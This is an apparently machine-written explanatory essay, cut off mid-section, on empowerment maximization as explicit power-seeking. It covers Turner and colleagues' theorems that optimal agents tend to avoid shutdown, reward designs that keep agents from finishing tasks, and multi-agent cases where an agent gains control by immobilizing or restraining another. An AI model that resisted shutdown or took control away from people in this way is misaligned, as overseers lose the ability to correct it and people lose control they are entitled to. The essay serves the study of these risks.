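# Empowerment maximization as power-seeking, and what it costs other agents

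## What empowerment measures and how an agent maximizes it

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will sense in the future. The agent can be an animal, a robot or a computer program, as long as it can act and sense some of what follows. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s, and its unit is the bit. An agent's empowerment is high when its different actions lead to different results that it can notice, and zero when every action leaves it sensing the same thing.

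Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a quantity that an organism could use to judge its own situation without relying on the slow and often fatal feedback of natural selection. *Empowerment*, a companion paper Klyubin and colleagues published the same year, lists some things that already seem to do this job in particular cases: the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. Each increases the range of things the organism could do next. Othello players use a similar measure called mobility, the number of moves open to a player, and they do well to keep it high. Klyubin and colleagues summarized the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and part of that phrase became the title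 of their longer 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*.

Their main hypothesis was about biology. Computer scientists have since used empowerment as a reward for artificial agents. An agent that maximizes this reward pursues control as its goal, while an agent with some other goal might pursue control only as a means.

### The channel from actions to sensations

In the formal model, the agent reads its sensor and takes an action at each time step. The action changes the world, and the changed world determines the next reading. The "sensor" is whatever part of the world's state is used in the calculation to tell outcomes apart. It may be the whole state or a single fact, such as the agent's position.

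Klyubin and colleagues treat one stretch of this loop as a communication channel. In Shannon's theory, a channel carries a message from a sender to a receiver, and noise may garble it. Here the agent is both sender and receiver. The message is a sequence of n actions, and the agent receives the sensor reading after the last of them. The whole message gets through if someone who saw only that reading could work out which sequence the agent chose, and none of it does if the reading would have been the same whatever the agent did.

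Mutual information puts a number on this. Write s for the state in which the agent starts, A for its action sequence and S′ for the final reading. Then

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the final reading before anyone knows what the agent will do. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. Their difference is the part of the variety in the agent's future that its own choices account for.

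The result depends on p(a), the probability with which the agent picks each sequence. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the best case:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information the channel can carry per use. The number of steps n is the empowerment horizon.

Taking the maximum over action distributions can change the result considerably. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If the agent chose uniformly among them, it would reach the first outcome 99% of the time, and the mutual information would be less than a tenth of a bit. The maximum, or capacity, is one bit, because the agent could choose the last action half the time.

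In a deterministic world each sequence has exactly one outcome, so the second entropy term is zero. What remains is the entropy of the final reading. That is largest when all the reachable readings are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, put it, the measure reduces to

E(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes reachable in n steps)

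Empowerment measures an agent's options by the number of distinct outcomes its actions can reach. Actions that lead to the same outcome count once. Two reachable outcomes give one bit of empowerment, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another bit.

### A worked example on a grid

For example, an agent on a floor of square cells can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. Its sensor reports which cell it occupies, and the empowerment horizon is two steps.

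There are 25 two-step sequences. On open floor they end in only 13 different cells, since north then east ends where east then north does, and five of the 25 sequences finish back at the start. The empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. An agent that chose evenly among the 25 sequences would return home too often and would transmit only 3.54 bits. It reaches 3.70 by adjusting the weights until all 13 cells are equally likely. For a general horizon Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells on an open grid as 2n² + 2n + 1. Walls lower the count:

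| Where the agent is | Outcomes reachable in two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner of a large room | 6 | 2.58 |
| Middle of a corridor one cell wide | 5 | 2.32 |
| Closed room of two cells by two | 4 | 2.00 |
| Off state | 1 | 0 |

An off state is one in which the agent's actions change nothing, so it cannot leave by its own actions and all 25 sequences have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling death this way. Once a predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

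Because empowerment is logarithmic, the amount lost depends on the proportion of outcomes removed. Backing into a corner removes seven of the agent's 13 outcomes and lowers empowerment by a little over one bit. Going from the closed room to the off state removes only three outcomes but lowers empowerment by two bits, since it divides the number of outcomes by four.

The same researchers mapped empowerment across a 10-by-10 maze with a five-step horizon. It ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). With longer horizons, the cells with high empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation at each cell covered only a few steps.

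### Noise and the choice of sensor

Randomness lowers empowerment because it weakens the link between an agent's actions and their outcomes. Suppose an agent has two actions that lead to two different outcomes, which gives it one bit of empowerment. If the outcomes are randomly swapped one time in ten, its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If they are swapped half the time, its empowerment is zero, even though both outcomes still occur as often as before.

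Jung and colleagues describe empowerment under noise as the logarithm of the *effective* number of outcomes. In one of their examples, a state with two actions whose possible results partly overlap has 1.71 effective outcomes. A state where the two results are fully distinct has 2, and a state with no exit has 1. Another agent whose moves are hard to predict lowers this number, as any other noise does.

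Two ideas related to empowerment also favour keeping many futures available. In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed causal entropic forces in physics, which push a system towards states from which it can follow a great diversity of future paths. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) places a variant of these forces in the same mathematical family as empowerment. *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019) applies the second idea, future state maximization, to simulated flocks in which each agent moves to maximize the number of different visual scenes it expects to be able to reach.

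The sensor determines which actions count as different options. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is a different act from turning it with the right. The two count as one option if the sensor registers only the page now showing, but as two if it also registers the feeling of the moving hand.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* measures an agent's five-step empowerment on a grid with and without a box. Without a box, empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, in every cell. If there is a box the agent can push, and the sensor registers the box's position as well as the agent's, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because routes that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the sensor registers only the agent's position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere again, so by this measure the agent gains nothing from being near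 the box, even though it can still push it. A box that can't be moved blocks some paths, which reduces the lowest values to 5.86 bits.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence in trained agents. The researchers simulated an ant-like robot in a walled arena with a ball. When the sensor covered all 42 variables describing the robot and the ball, the trained robot walked to the central area and stayed there. When the sensor covered only the ball's position, it walked to the ball. In Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, the researchers limited the sensor to the agent's inventory. They did not want the agent to be empowered over its own health and hunger, because fine control of a health reading includes the ability to lower it.

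A sensor can also register too much. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent could sense a record of every action it had taken, it could tell all its action sequences apart wherever it was. Every state would then have the same empowerment, so maximizing empowerment would give the agent no reason to prefer one state to another. We can therefore predict little about what an empowerment-maximizing agent will do until its sensor is specified.

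### Control an agent has and control it uses

Everything so far concerns potential empowerment, the control available in a state whether or not the agent uses it. Effective empowerment is the information that the agent's actual behaviour carries into the future. It uses the same formula for mutual information, but with the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best case, so it can equal but never exceed potential empowerment.

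*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with two ways a hiker can be in control of a mountain. A hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there, with every trail down still available, has high potential empowerment but is not using it. A hiker who takes different trails down on different occasions is turning that potential into effective empowerment.

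*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) stresses that the p(a) in the definition is only a device for scoring the state, not a forecast of what the agent will do. In the grid example, an agent on open floor scores 3.70 bits even if it never moves again.

Definitions also differ over what counts as a choice. In the 2005 version, the agent fixes all n actions in advance and carries them out without observing what happens. Recent work, including that of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, usually lets each action depend on what the agent has seen so far, so the agent chooses a way of behaving, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy or a skill. This can give a higher empowerment value in a noisy world, because the agent can correct for accidents, but the value stays the same on the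 deterministic grid.

### Acting on the measure

The simplest empowerment-maximizing agent is greedy. For each available action, it predicts the next state and computes that state's empowerment. It then takes the action with the highest score, or the highest average score if the result is uncertain. In the grid example, an agent that starts in the corner of a large room can reach 6 cells. A step along the wall raises this to 8, a step away from the wall raises it to 11, and two more steps raise it to 12 and then 13. After those four moves, no neighbouring cell scores higher than its own, so the agent has no reason to move, even to visit the cells it can now reach.

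*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes a greedy agent that may prefer to stand at the top of a cliff, because jumping off is one more thing it could do. It will not jump, because its empowerment would be low at the bottom, where it would be broken or face a long climb back. This behavior relies on an accurate model of what happens at the edge. If the agent's footing is uncertain, the risk of an accidental fall lowers the average score of the edge, and the agent stands a little further back.

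The greedy rule can produce behaviour that looks purposeful. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues applied it to a pole hinged on a moving cart, a standard test in control theory. The usual goal is to keep the pole upright, but they specified no goal. An empowerment maximizer still favours the upright position, because a small push there makes a large and predictable difference to where the pole ends up.

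A more far-sighted agent adds up empowerment over time. Ji and colleagues define its policy as the one that maximizes the expected value of

E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states that the agent visits and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, empowerment ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as empowerment now.

The discount factor sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the agent adds up its rewards. The empowerment horizon n is a separate quantity, the number of steps over which reachable outcomes count towards a single state's score. Suppose n is two and the agent is deep inside a long corridor that opens into a hall. Every nearby cell scores 2.32 bits, so a greedy agent has no reason to move. An agent with the same n that maximizes the discounted objective heads for the hall, because states there score up to 3.70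 bits. Ji and colleagues replace the fixed n with a random stopping time, so in their definitions one discount factor sets both horizons.

In one of the paper's grid experiments, an agent that maximizes the discounted objective starts at the bottom of a hallway. A key at the top opens regions it cannot otherwise enter. The agent gets no reward for having the key or for entering those regions, but it picks up the key, carries it to the middle of the space and stops there, at the point from which it can carry out the largest number of distinguishable behaviours.

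For a long time such demonstrations stayed small because the calculation takes so much computation. With five moves there are 5ⁿ sequences to compare at a horizon of n steps, which is almost ten million at a horizon of ten, and the agent has to repeat the comparison for every state it might visit. *Scaling Empowered Agents* avoids this enumeration by training a set of skills, together with a classifier that predicts which skill the agent was following from where it started and where it ended up. The more accurate the predictions are, the more information the end state carries about the skill, and their average success gives a lower bound on the potential empowerment of the starting state. A second policy then takes this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where it is high.

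Agents trained this way keep gaining control separate from using it. A simulated robot gripper moved behind a group of blocks and stayed there. When the experimenters switched it to one of the learned skills, it knocked the blocks in the direction that skill specified. In the game Crafter, the second policy collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and made tools, and its estimated empowerment rose during the episode. It completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per episode, with no reward for any of them.

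## Why rewarding options makes power the goal

An agent that isn't rewarded for empowerment may still seek control by gathering money, tools and freedom of movement, because these help with many tasks. This is instrumental power-seeking. An agent rewarded for empowerment engages in explicit power-seeking, because its objective rewards control itself. The two kinds of behaviour can look the same from outside, but the reasons to expect them differ, and they stop at different points.

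### Power as a means to other goals

Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues gave the instrumental argument its best-known mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves through a finite set of states, collects a reward in each one and discounts later rewards by a factor γ. They do not fix the reward function. They take a probability distribution over reward functions and ask how well an optimal agent would do from a given state on average. As the philosopher Thorstad restates it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), their measure is

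POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the total discounted reward from s onwards under the best policy, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the state the agent already occupies. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per future step that an agent could expect from s before anyone knows its goal.

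For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and an agent must choose one of k final states and stay there. Its POWER is the average value of the highest of the k rewards, k/(k + 1), and its empowerment is log₂ k.

| Final states to choose from | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 |
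| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 |

Both measures rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off. If rewards cannot exceed 1, an agent with 16 options can already expect nearly the maximum reward, so another thousand options add little. Empowerment keeps rising by one bit each time the number of options doubles. The measures also differ in the first row, where an agent with only one possible future has zero empowerment but a POWER of 0.50, because that future happens to suit some goals.

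Turner and colleagues' main theorems compare states by the futures available from them. Each policy produces a list of how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state. State s offers at least as many options as state s′ if a single set of swaps between pairs of states turns every list available from s′ into a list available from s. Then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for "most" reward distributions, whatever the discount factor.

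"Most" here refers to the variants of a reward distribution made by reassigning the same rewards to different states. For any distribution over a finite number of reward functions, at least as many of these variants favour s as favour s′. A companion theorem compares two actions that lead into separate regions the agent cannot otherwise reach. If the first region contains a copy of the second in the same sense, the first action is optimal for at least as many variants as the second action.

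In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off or enter a hall with three exits, each leading to a different final state. It is patient enough to care only about the final state. Its reward function could rank any one of the four final states (the three exits and being off) above the rest, and in three of those four cases the agent enters the hall. Turner and colleagues infer that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

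### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents with those goals will pursue it. Money would help most people with their plans, yet few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they value other things as well. To argue for catastrophe, one must also show that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

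Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish that conclusion. They concern an agent's reluctance to be shut down, which matters mainly if the agent is already pursuing something terrible. He adds that POWER is compatible with good intentions, since an agent that wants to save the whales can do so more easily with more POWER. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

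Defenders can grant most of this. Turner and colleagues presented resource accumulation as a conjecture, and a theorem about shutdown is useful even without that conjecture. Operators rely on being able to switch an AI system off when they find a mistake. If an agent's goals are nearly right but it resists being switched off, the remaining errors in its goals will stay.

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where every state is one step from every other. Each state might stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the futures available elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions would send the agent there. If that prediction is right, designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent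 might see that these states are much alike and value them alike. In that case the prediction would be wrong, and counting states, the method the shutdown argument also uses, would be a poor way to predict behaviour.

A defender's best answer is probably to count only the differences that goals are about. Most tasks people would give an agent concern the outside world, so all of Dreamland would count as one outcome, like the off state, while the outside world would still count as many. This preserves the prediction but requires an assumption about the content of goals that the original theorem did not need.

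Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permuted versions of them. He describes an agent that assigns 3 to being off and no more than 2 to anything else. It switches itself off, even though most permutations of those values would have kept it on. He compares it with a person who helps an old lady across the street. Most permutations of the person's values would favour one of the many crimes they could have committed instead, but that does not make their decency a matter of luck, because upbringing shaped their values just as training shapes an agent's.

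One reply is to count only goals that training could plausibly produce. Thorstad lists a 2023 theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about trained agents among the extensions of Turner and colleagues' model. Another reply does not rely on counting. Most ordinary tasks earn nothing once the agent is off, so an agent that optimizes for one of them has a reason to stay on. Neither reply establishes how far the agent would go to stay on. The theorems are sound, but using them as a forecast requires knowing which reward functions training produces, and they do not show that.

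### Options as the reward

A designer who rewards empowerment directly gives the agent an incentive to seek power. Empowerment assigns a number to each state, so it is a reward function, one of the many that Turner and colleagues average over. By definition, an agent that optimizes this reward will favour states with more distinguishable outcomes, so we can predict this without assuming a distribution over goals or symmetry between states. The off state always has the lowest possible score under this reward, although it can be the best state under some task rewards.

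Some of Thorstad's doubts still apply when an agent is rewarded for having options. Training on a reward does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it in new situations, and wanting options is not the same as wanting to disempower anyone. Whether one agent's options come at the expense of another's depends on how they share their environment.

Suppose Dreamland has 100 states. An agent inside can reach all of them within two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, compared with 3.70 bits on the open floor of the earlier grid. A two-step empowerment maximizer at the entrance would therefore walk in and stay, however pointless the states were, as long as its sensor registered which state it was in. If the sensor registered only the outside world, its empowerment in Dreamland would be zero.

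An empowerment maximizer's task also never ends. A robot rewarded for delivering a parcel has a reason to collect keys and maps beforehand, but they bring it no further reward after the delivery. An empowerment maximizer is rewarded at every step for as long as it keeps its options. It may stop moving, as the agent on the grid did, but it stops where its control is greatest and has a reason to move again if a better position becomes available.

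An agent that maximizes discounted empowerment gives up control only to get more later. Suppose its discount factor γ is 0.9 and it is on open floor, where its empowerment is 3.70 bits. A corridor with an empowerment of 2.32 bits in each cell leads to a place with four times as many reachable outcomes as the open floor, or 5.70 bits. Staying put is worth 3.70/(1 − 0.9), or 37.0. Going through eight corridor cells and remaining at the far end is worth 37.8, and going through nine is worth 36.3, so the agent accepts a corridor of up to eight cells. If the far end held a parcel's destination but no extra options, the agent would not enter the corridor at all.

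### The claim that reward maximizers already seek empowerment

The distinction between explicit and instrumental power-seeking would be less clear if the ideal reward maximizer also maximized empowerment. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that it does. Their subject is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly general agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by a prior probability and by the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could do this. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the exhaustive search over future actions by learning to predict its own behaviour.

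Self-AIXI maintains a weighted mixture of policies, ζ. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty, with weight λ, for the difference between ζ and the optimal policy π*. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two agree. They then derive an identity for variational empowerment, an approximation to empowerment that learning algorithms can compute. Simplified, it reads

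variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence between π* and ζ

As the agent learns, its policy approaches the optimal one and the divergence shrinks towards zero, so variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that power-seeking in such agents is a strategy for securing reward but is also partly intrinsic, because it follows directly from maximizing empowerment.

The identity does not support such a strong conclusion. Removing the divergence raises the approximation to the true empowerment of the agent's current situation, but it gives the agent no reason to move to a situation where the true empowerment is higher. The penalty is also Hayashi and Takahashi's addition to Self-AIXI, and setting λ to zero restores the original. They show that even with the penalty, the agent's performance converges to AIXI's, so in the long run it behaves like an agent that pursues reward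 and seeks control where control brings reward.

The paper's illustration works better than its proof. An agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which offers more actions and more to learn. An agent that looks only at immediate reward has no preference, but one with an empowerment bonus picks the region that gives it more control. Any agent given such a bonus makes the same choice, whether or not it resembles AIXI. The paper contains no experiments.

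### Treating means as ends

Adding a bonus for something useful may seem harmless, since the agent would need it anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. Their example has three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0, where the agent spends most of its time
- an instrumental goal, with a reward of −1, which the agent must pass through
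- a terminal goal, with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state

An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but not at the terminal goal.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the designer assigns a reward of 5 to the instrumental goal, because reaching it is progress. Going round the cycle earns 1.03 per step under this altered reward and staying at the instrumental goal earns 5, so the agent stays. It then earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst average possible in this world.

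Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about mixtures of a state's reward and its value, which is the further reward an optimal agent can expect from that state. For any fixed proportion of value in the mixture, however small, some choices of M and ε leave the agent with −1 per step. They trace the problem to an environment where the best states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding states are easy to occupy indefinitely.

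Designers can make this mistake without meaning to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. People's choices reflect what they expect to happen later, but a common method of learning rewards from choices treats each choice as evidence of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this method can learn the value function instead of the reward. They cite an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on the video game Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, which had to climb a ladder on its way to a key but stayed on the top rung. They also describe a perverse case in which people want an agent to shut down, but the agent receives the learned reward for steps towards shutdown and stays on to keep collecting it.

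An empowerment bonus is much like these rewards. Control is useful for many goals, an agent can often keep it indefinitely, and finishing a task can mean giving some of it up. Suppose finishing a task gives a one-time reward of 10 but leaves the agent in the closed two-by-two room of the earlier grid, with 2.00 bits of empowerment instead of 3.70. If the designer adds a bonus of w per bit at every step, an agent that finishes loses 1.70w per step from then on. With γ at 0.9, the discounted loss totals 17w, so the agent won't finish if w is above 0.59. A more far-sighted agent gives later losses more weight, so a smaller bonus is enough to stop it. With γ at 0.99, the loss totals 170w, and the agent won't finish if w is 0.06.

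Marklund and colleagues' theorem does not cover empowerment directly, since empowerment and value are different functions. The arithmetic requires only that a task reduce the agent's options, but many tasks don't reduce them. An empowerment bonus may even help an agent with a task that requires tools.

### What trained agents do

The best evidence so far on these predictions comes from the Crafter experiment in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. In each episode, the gathering policy seeks states with high empowerment for 100 steps. One randomly chosen skill then runs for up to 900 more, using the control gained in the first phase.

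The agents completed seven or eight of 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps of training. The best earlier method without an external reward completed about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agents' score is an average over five training runs, each tested in 128 random worlds, and it counts achievements from both phases of the episode.

Several of the behaviours match what theorists had predicted. The agents gathered materials and made tools, and early in training they learned to build a "house" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. They also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. A dead agent controls nothing, so the agents had reason to stay alive even though survival was not directly rewarded. Ji and colleagues compared this with an agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it survived. That agent learned to survive but not to do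 the more complex crafting.

These behaviours came from different phases. In one episode that Ji and colleagues trace in detail, the gathering policy got as far as making a wooden sword. The agent then used its skills to make a pickaxe, plant a tree, collect stone, build a furnace and defeat an enemy. The experimenters set when the agent switched from gathering control to using it, and nothing in the gathering policy's own reward would make it stop.

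There are other reasons for caution. The sensor covered only the inventory, 12 of the 1,345 numbers the agent observes. Many of Crafter's achievements consist of collecting or making things, so rewarding control over the inventory steers the agent towards them. The main pictures of tool-making, house-building and fighting each come from a single training run, although the paper's appendix has selected examples of building from the other four.

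The achievement count is also an imperfect guide to empowerment. The reward for each skill includes a correction term that keeps it an estimate of information. Agents trained entirely without that term completed more than nine achievements, but their reward no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. Another variant kept a high achievement count while its empowerment estimate collapsed. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding control can produce resource-gathering, tool use and self-defence, but weaker evidence that the agents with the most empowerment do these things best.

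### Whether bits are power

Everyday power is the ability to get what one wants, whereas empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can reach, whether or not anyone could want them. *The Geometry of Empowerment* contains a theorem that connects the two. Ji and colleagues consider a world with finitely many states and assign each a random reward, independently and without favoring any state. The agent picks whichever of its skills yields the most reward. They prove that its average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information that its choice of skill gives about future states. This average resembles POWER, so in such worlds high empowerment guarantees some ability to pursue an unknown goal.

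The guarantee is only a minimum, and it does not correctly rank states by their average reward over random goals. Suppose that from one state an agent can go to either of two places and almost always arrive, while from another it can aim for any of three places but often lands in the wrong one. The first state can have more empowerment even though the second gives a higher average reward.

In continuous worlds the guarantee fails altogether. A robot that can place its hand at any of 1,024 positions within a millimetre, and can sense which one it chose, has ten bits of empowerment over something irrelevant to almost every task. With finer placement and a finer sensor, its empowerment grows without limit. Ji and colleagues prove more generally that in some worlds skills carry unlimited information while all their outcomes lie as close together as one likes, so any smoothly varying reward is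 nearly the same for all of them. Even with finitely many states, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the gain in reward is close to zero, if the rewards that matter vary along dimensions the agent does not control.

This happened in the simulated ant arena of *Scaling Empowered Agents*. With one version of the classifier that identifies skills, training produced tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, and the ant hardly went anywhere. Another version led to higher estimated empowerment than the standard method but worse behaviour. To address this, the researchers added random noise to the readings while training the classifier, so that only movements larger than the noise counted as different.

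The problem arises even without very fine distinctions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has three steps to act and four possible goals. In one arrangement, an assisting robot freezes everything except a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³, or 512, possible histories (nine bits), but can't achieve any of the goals. In the other arrangement, the switches do nothing and the person can achieve any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which gives 13 possible histories (3.70 bits). An empowerment maximizer picks the first arrangement, and its preference for it grows without limit as switches and steps are added.

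The example is about a robot that tries to empower a person, but the same arithmetic applies to an agent trying to empower itself. In another of the paper's examples, someone rewires an interface so that each command produces the result of a different one. The amount of information passing through the interface stays the same. With two goals, it is 0.9 bits before and after the rewiring, although the person who used to succeed 90% of the time now always fails. This example applies only to assistants, because an agent acting for itself could learn the new wiring and lose nothing.

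These cases are deliberately extreme. To test more ordinary ones, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's ability to attain the goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The situations included nothing like the useless switches, which made agreement more likely. More bits therefore tend to go with more power, but an agent that searches hard for the state with the most bits is the kind most likely to find an exception.

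Researchers have also begun to measure the empowerment of AI systems that nobody trained to seek it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), by Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, introduces EELMA, a method for agents built on language models. EELMA measures the control an agent exercises by estimating the mutual information between its actions and the states that follow. The paper reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between these estimates and task performance in language games and web navigation.

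Those correlations are useful for measuring competence without writing a separate test for every task. But they make it harder to interpret a high score as a sign of power-seeking, because an agent that is simply good at its assigned job will also score high. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent seeks power. They propose the estimate as a preliminary screen that could flag moments of unusual influence without anyone labeling them in advance. They also suggest using it as a training objective for language model agents, which would reward those agents for having control.

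## How one agent's control reduces another's

When two agents share an environment, each can change what the other senses. An agent that can't predict these changes has less control over what it will sense, so its empowerment falls. Researchers call this interference and treat it as noise. Interference gives an empowerment maximizer a reason to respond to other agents, even though it is rewarded only for its own control.

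### One lamp with two switches

Many staircases have a lamp with a switch at each end, and flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. The lamp follows the XOR ("exclusive or") rule, which means it is on when exactly one switch is up. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, studies this rule as a minimal case of two agents acting on one environment.

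Suppose agent A sets one switch, agent B sets the other at the same moment, and both then see the lamp. If B always leaves its switch down, A decides whether the lamp is on and has one bit of empowerment. If B sets its switch by tossing a coin, the lamp is on half the time whatever A does, and A has no empowerment. If B puts its switch up one time in ten, A has 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example of randomly swapped outcomes.

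Each agent's actual behaviour affects the other's empowerment but not its own. When both agents set their switches by tossing coins, neither has any control over the lamp, yet the two switches together determine its state. The pair sends one bit to the lamp, although neither agent sends any of it alone, and Capdepuy calls this synergy.

### The limit on shared control

Information theorists call a link with several senders and one receiver a multiple-access channel. Write A and B for the two agents' actions and R for the reading they share. If the agents choose independently,

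I(A; R) + I(B; R) ≤ I(A, B; R) ≤ H(R)

The middle term is the information that the two actions together give about the reading. It equals I(A; R) plus what B's action adds for someone who already knows A's. Because the agents choose independently, knowing A's action cannot make B's effect harder to detect, so this second part is at least I(B; R). The last term is the entropy of the reading, which limits how much information the actions can give about it. If the reading is whether a lamp is on or off, its entropy is at most one bit, so I(A; R) and I(B; R) cannot add up to more than one bit.

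This bound applies to the control that both agents exercise at the same time. Their potential empowerment can add up to more than the bound. If both leave their switches down, either could change the lamp alone, so each has one bit of empowerment and the total is two bits. But if A uses its full bit by choosing up and down equally often, B's empowerment falls to zero.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* describes control of a shared variable as "a limited resource" and infers that if one agent has full control, the other has none. For the lamp, this is true of control that an agent is using, but not of control it holds in reserve. The paper applies the idea to transfer empowerment, the capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. Rewarding a robot for its influence over a person could encourage it to take control away from that person, so the paper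 generally favors rewarding the robot for the person's influence over it.

Agents can divide a limited resource by taking turns. If A and B set their switches independently at every step, each can send at most about 0.21 bits per step when they share equally. If they alternate, with one holding still while the other acts, each sends one bit every other step, an average of 0.5 bits per step. Capdepuy found this solution in a numerical search over the ways two agents could use a common signal. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, prove that for a single step such a signal can make new ways of dividing the information possible but cannot raise the maximum total of new information the agents send.

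### Interference between separate sensors

Two agents can interfere with each other even if each cares only about its own position. If a rope joins them, for example, a pull by one moves the other. Information theorists call this an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver but its signal also reaches the other receiver.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, use this model for agents that move continuously. They approximate the effects of actions as linear and assume that the noise follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. For a single reading, their formula reduces to

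E₁ = ½ log₂(1 + signal / (interference + noise))

The signal is the variance that agent 1's own actions can produce in its sensor reading. Interference is the variance that agent 2's actions produce in that reading, and noise is the variance from everything else, such as sensor error. A limit on the strength of the actions keeps the signal finite.

Suppose the signal is 15, the noise 1 and the interference 4. Agent 1's empowerment is then ½ log₂(1 + 15/5), or one bit. If it immobilizes agent 2, the interference disappears and its empowerment rises to ½ log₂(1 + 15/1), or two bits. Its effective number of outcomes has doubled from two to four, although its own signal is still 15.

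In Shah and colleagues' calculation, interference depends on what agent 2 *could* do. They give each agent a distribution over possible actions, then adjust each agent's distribution in turn to give it the most control against the others. They stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own distribution. A strong neighbour therefore counts as interference even while it stands still. An agent that maximizes this version of empowerment has a reason to reduce its neighbour's ability to act, whereas in the lamp example it would be enough for B to leave its switch alone.

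### Four ways to regain control

Agent 1 can keep away from agent 2, predict it better, restrain it or coordinate with it. To compare these responses, suppose the agents are alike, so that agent 2 also starts with a signal of 15, noise of 1 and interference of 4.

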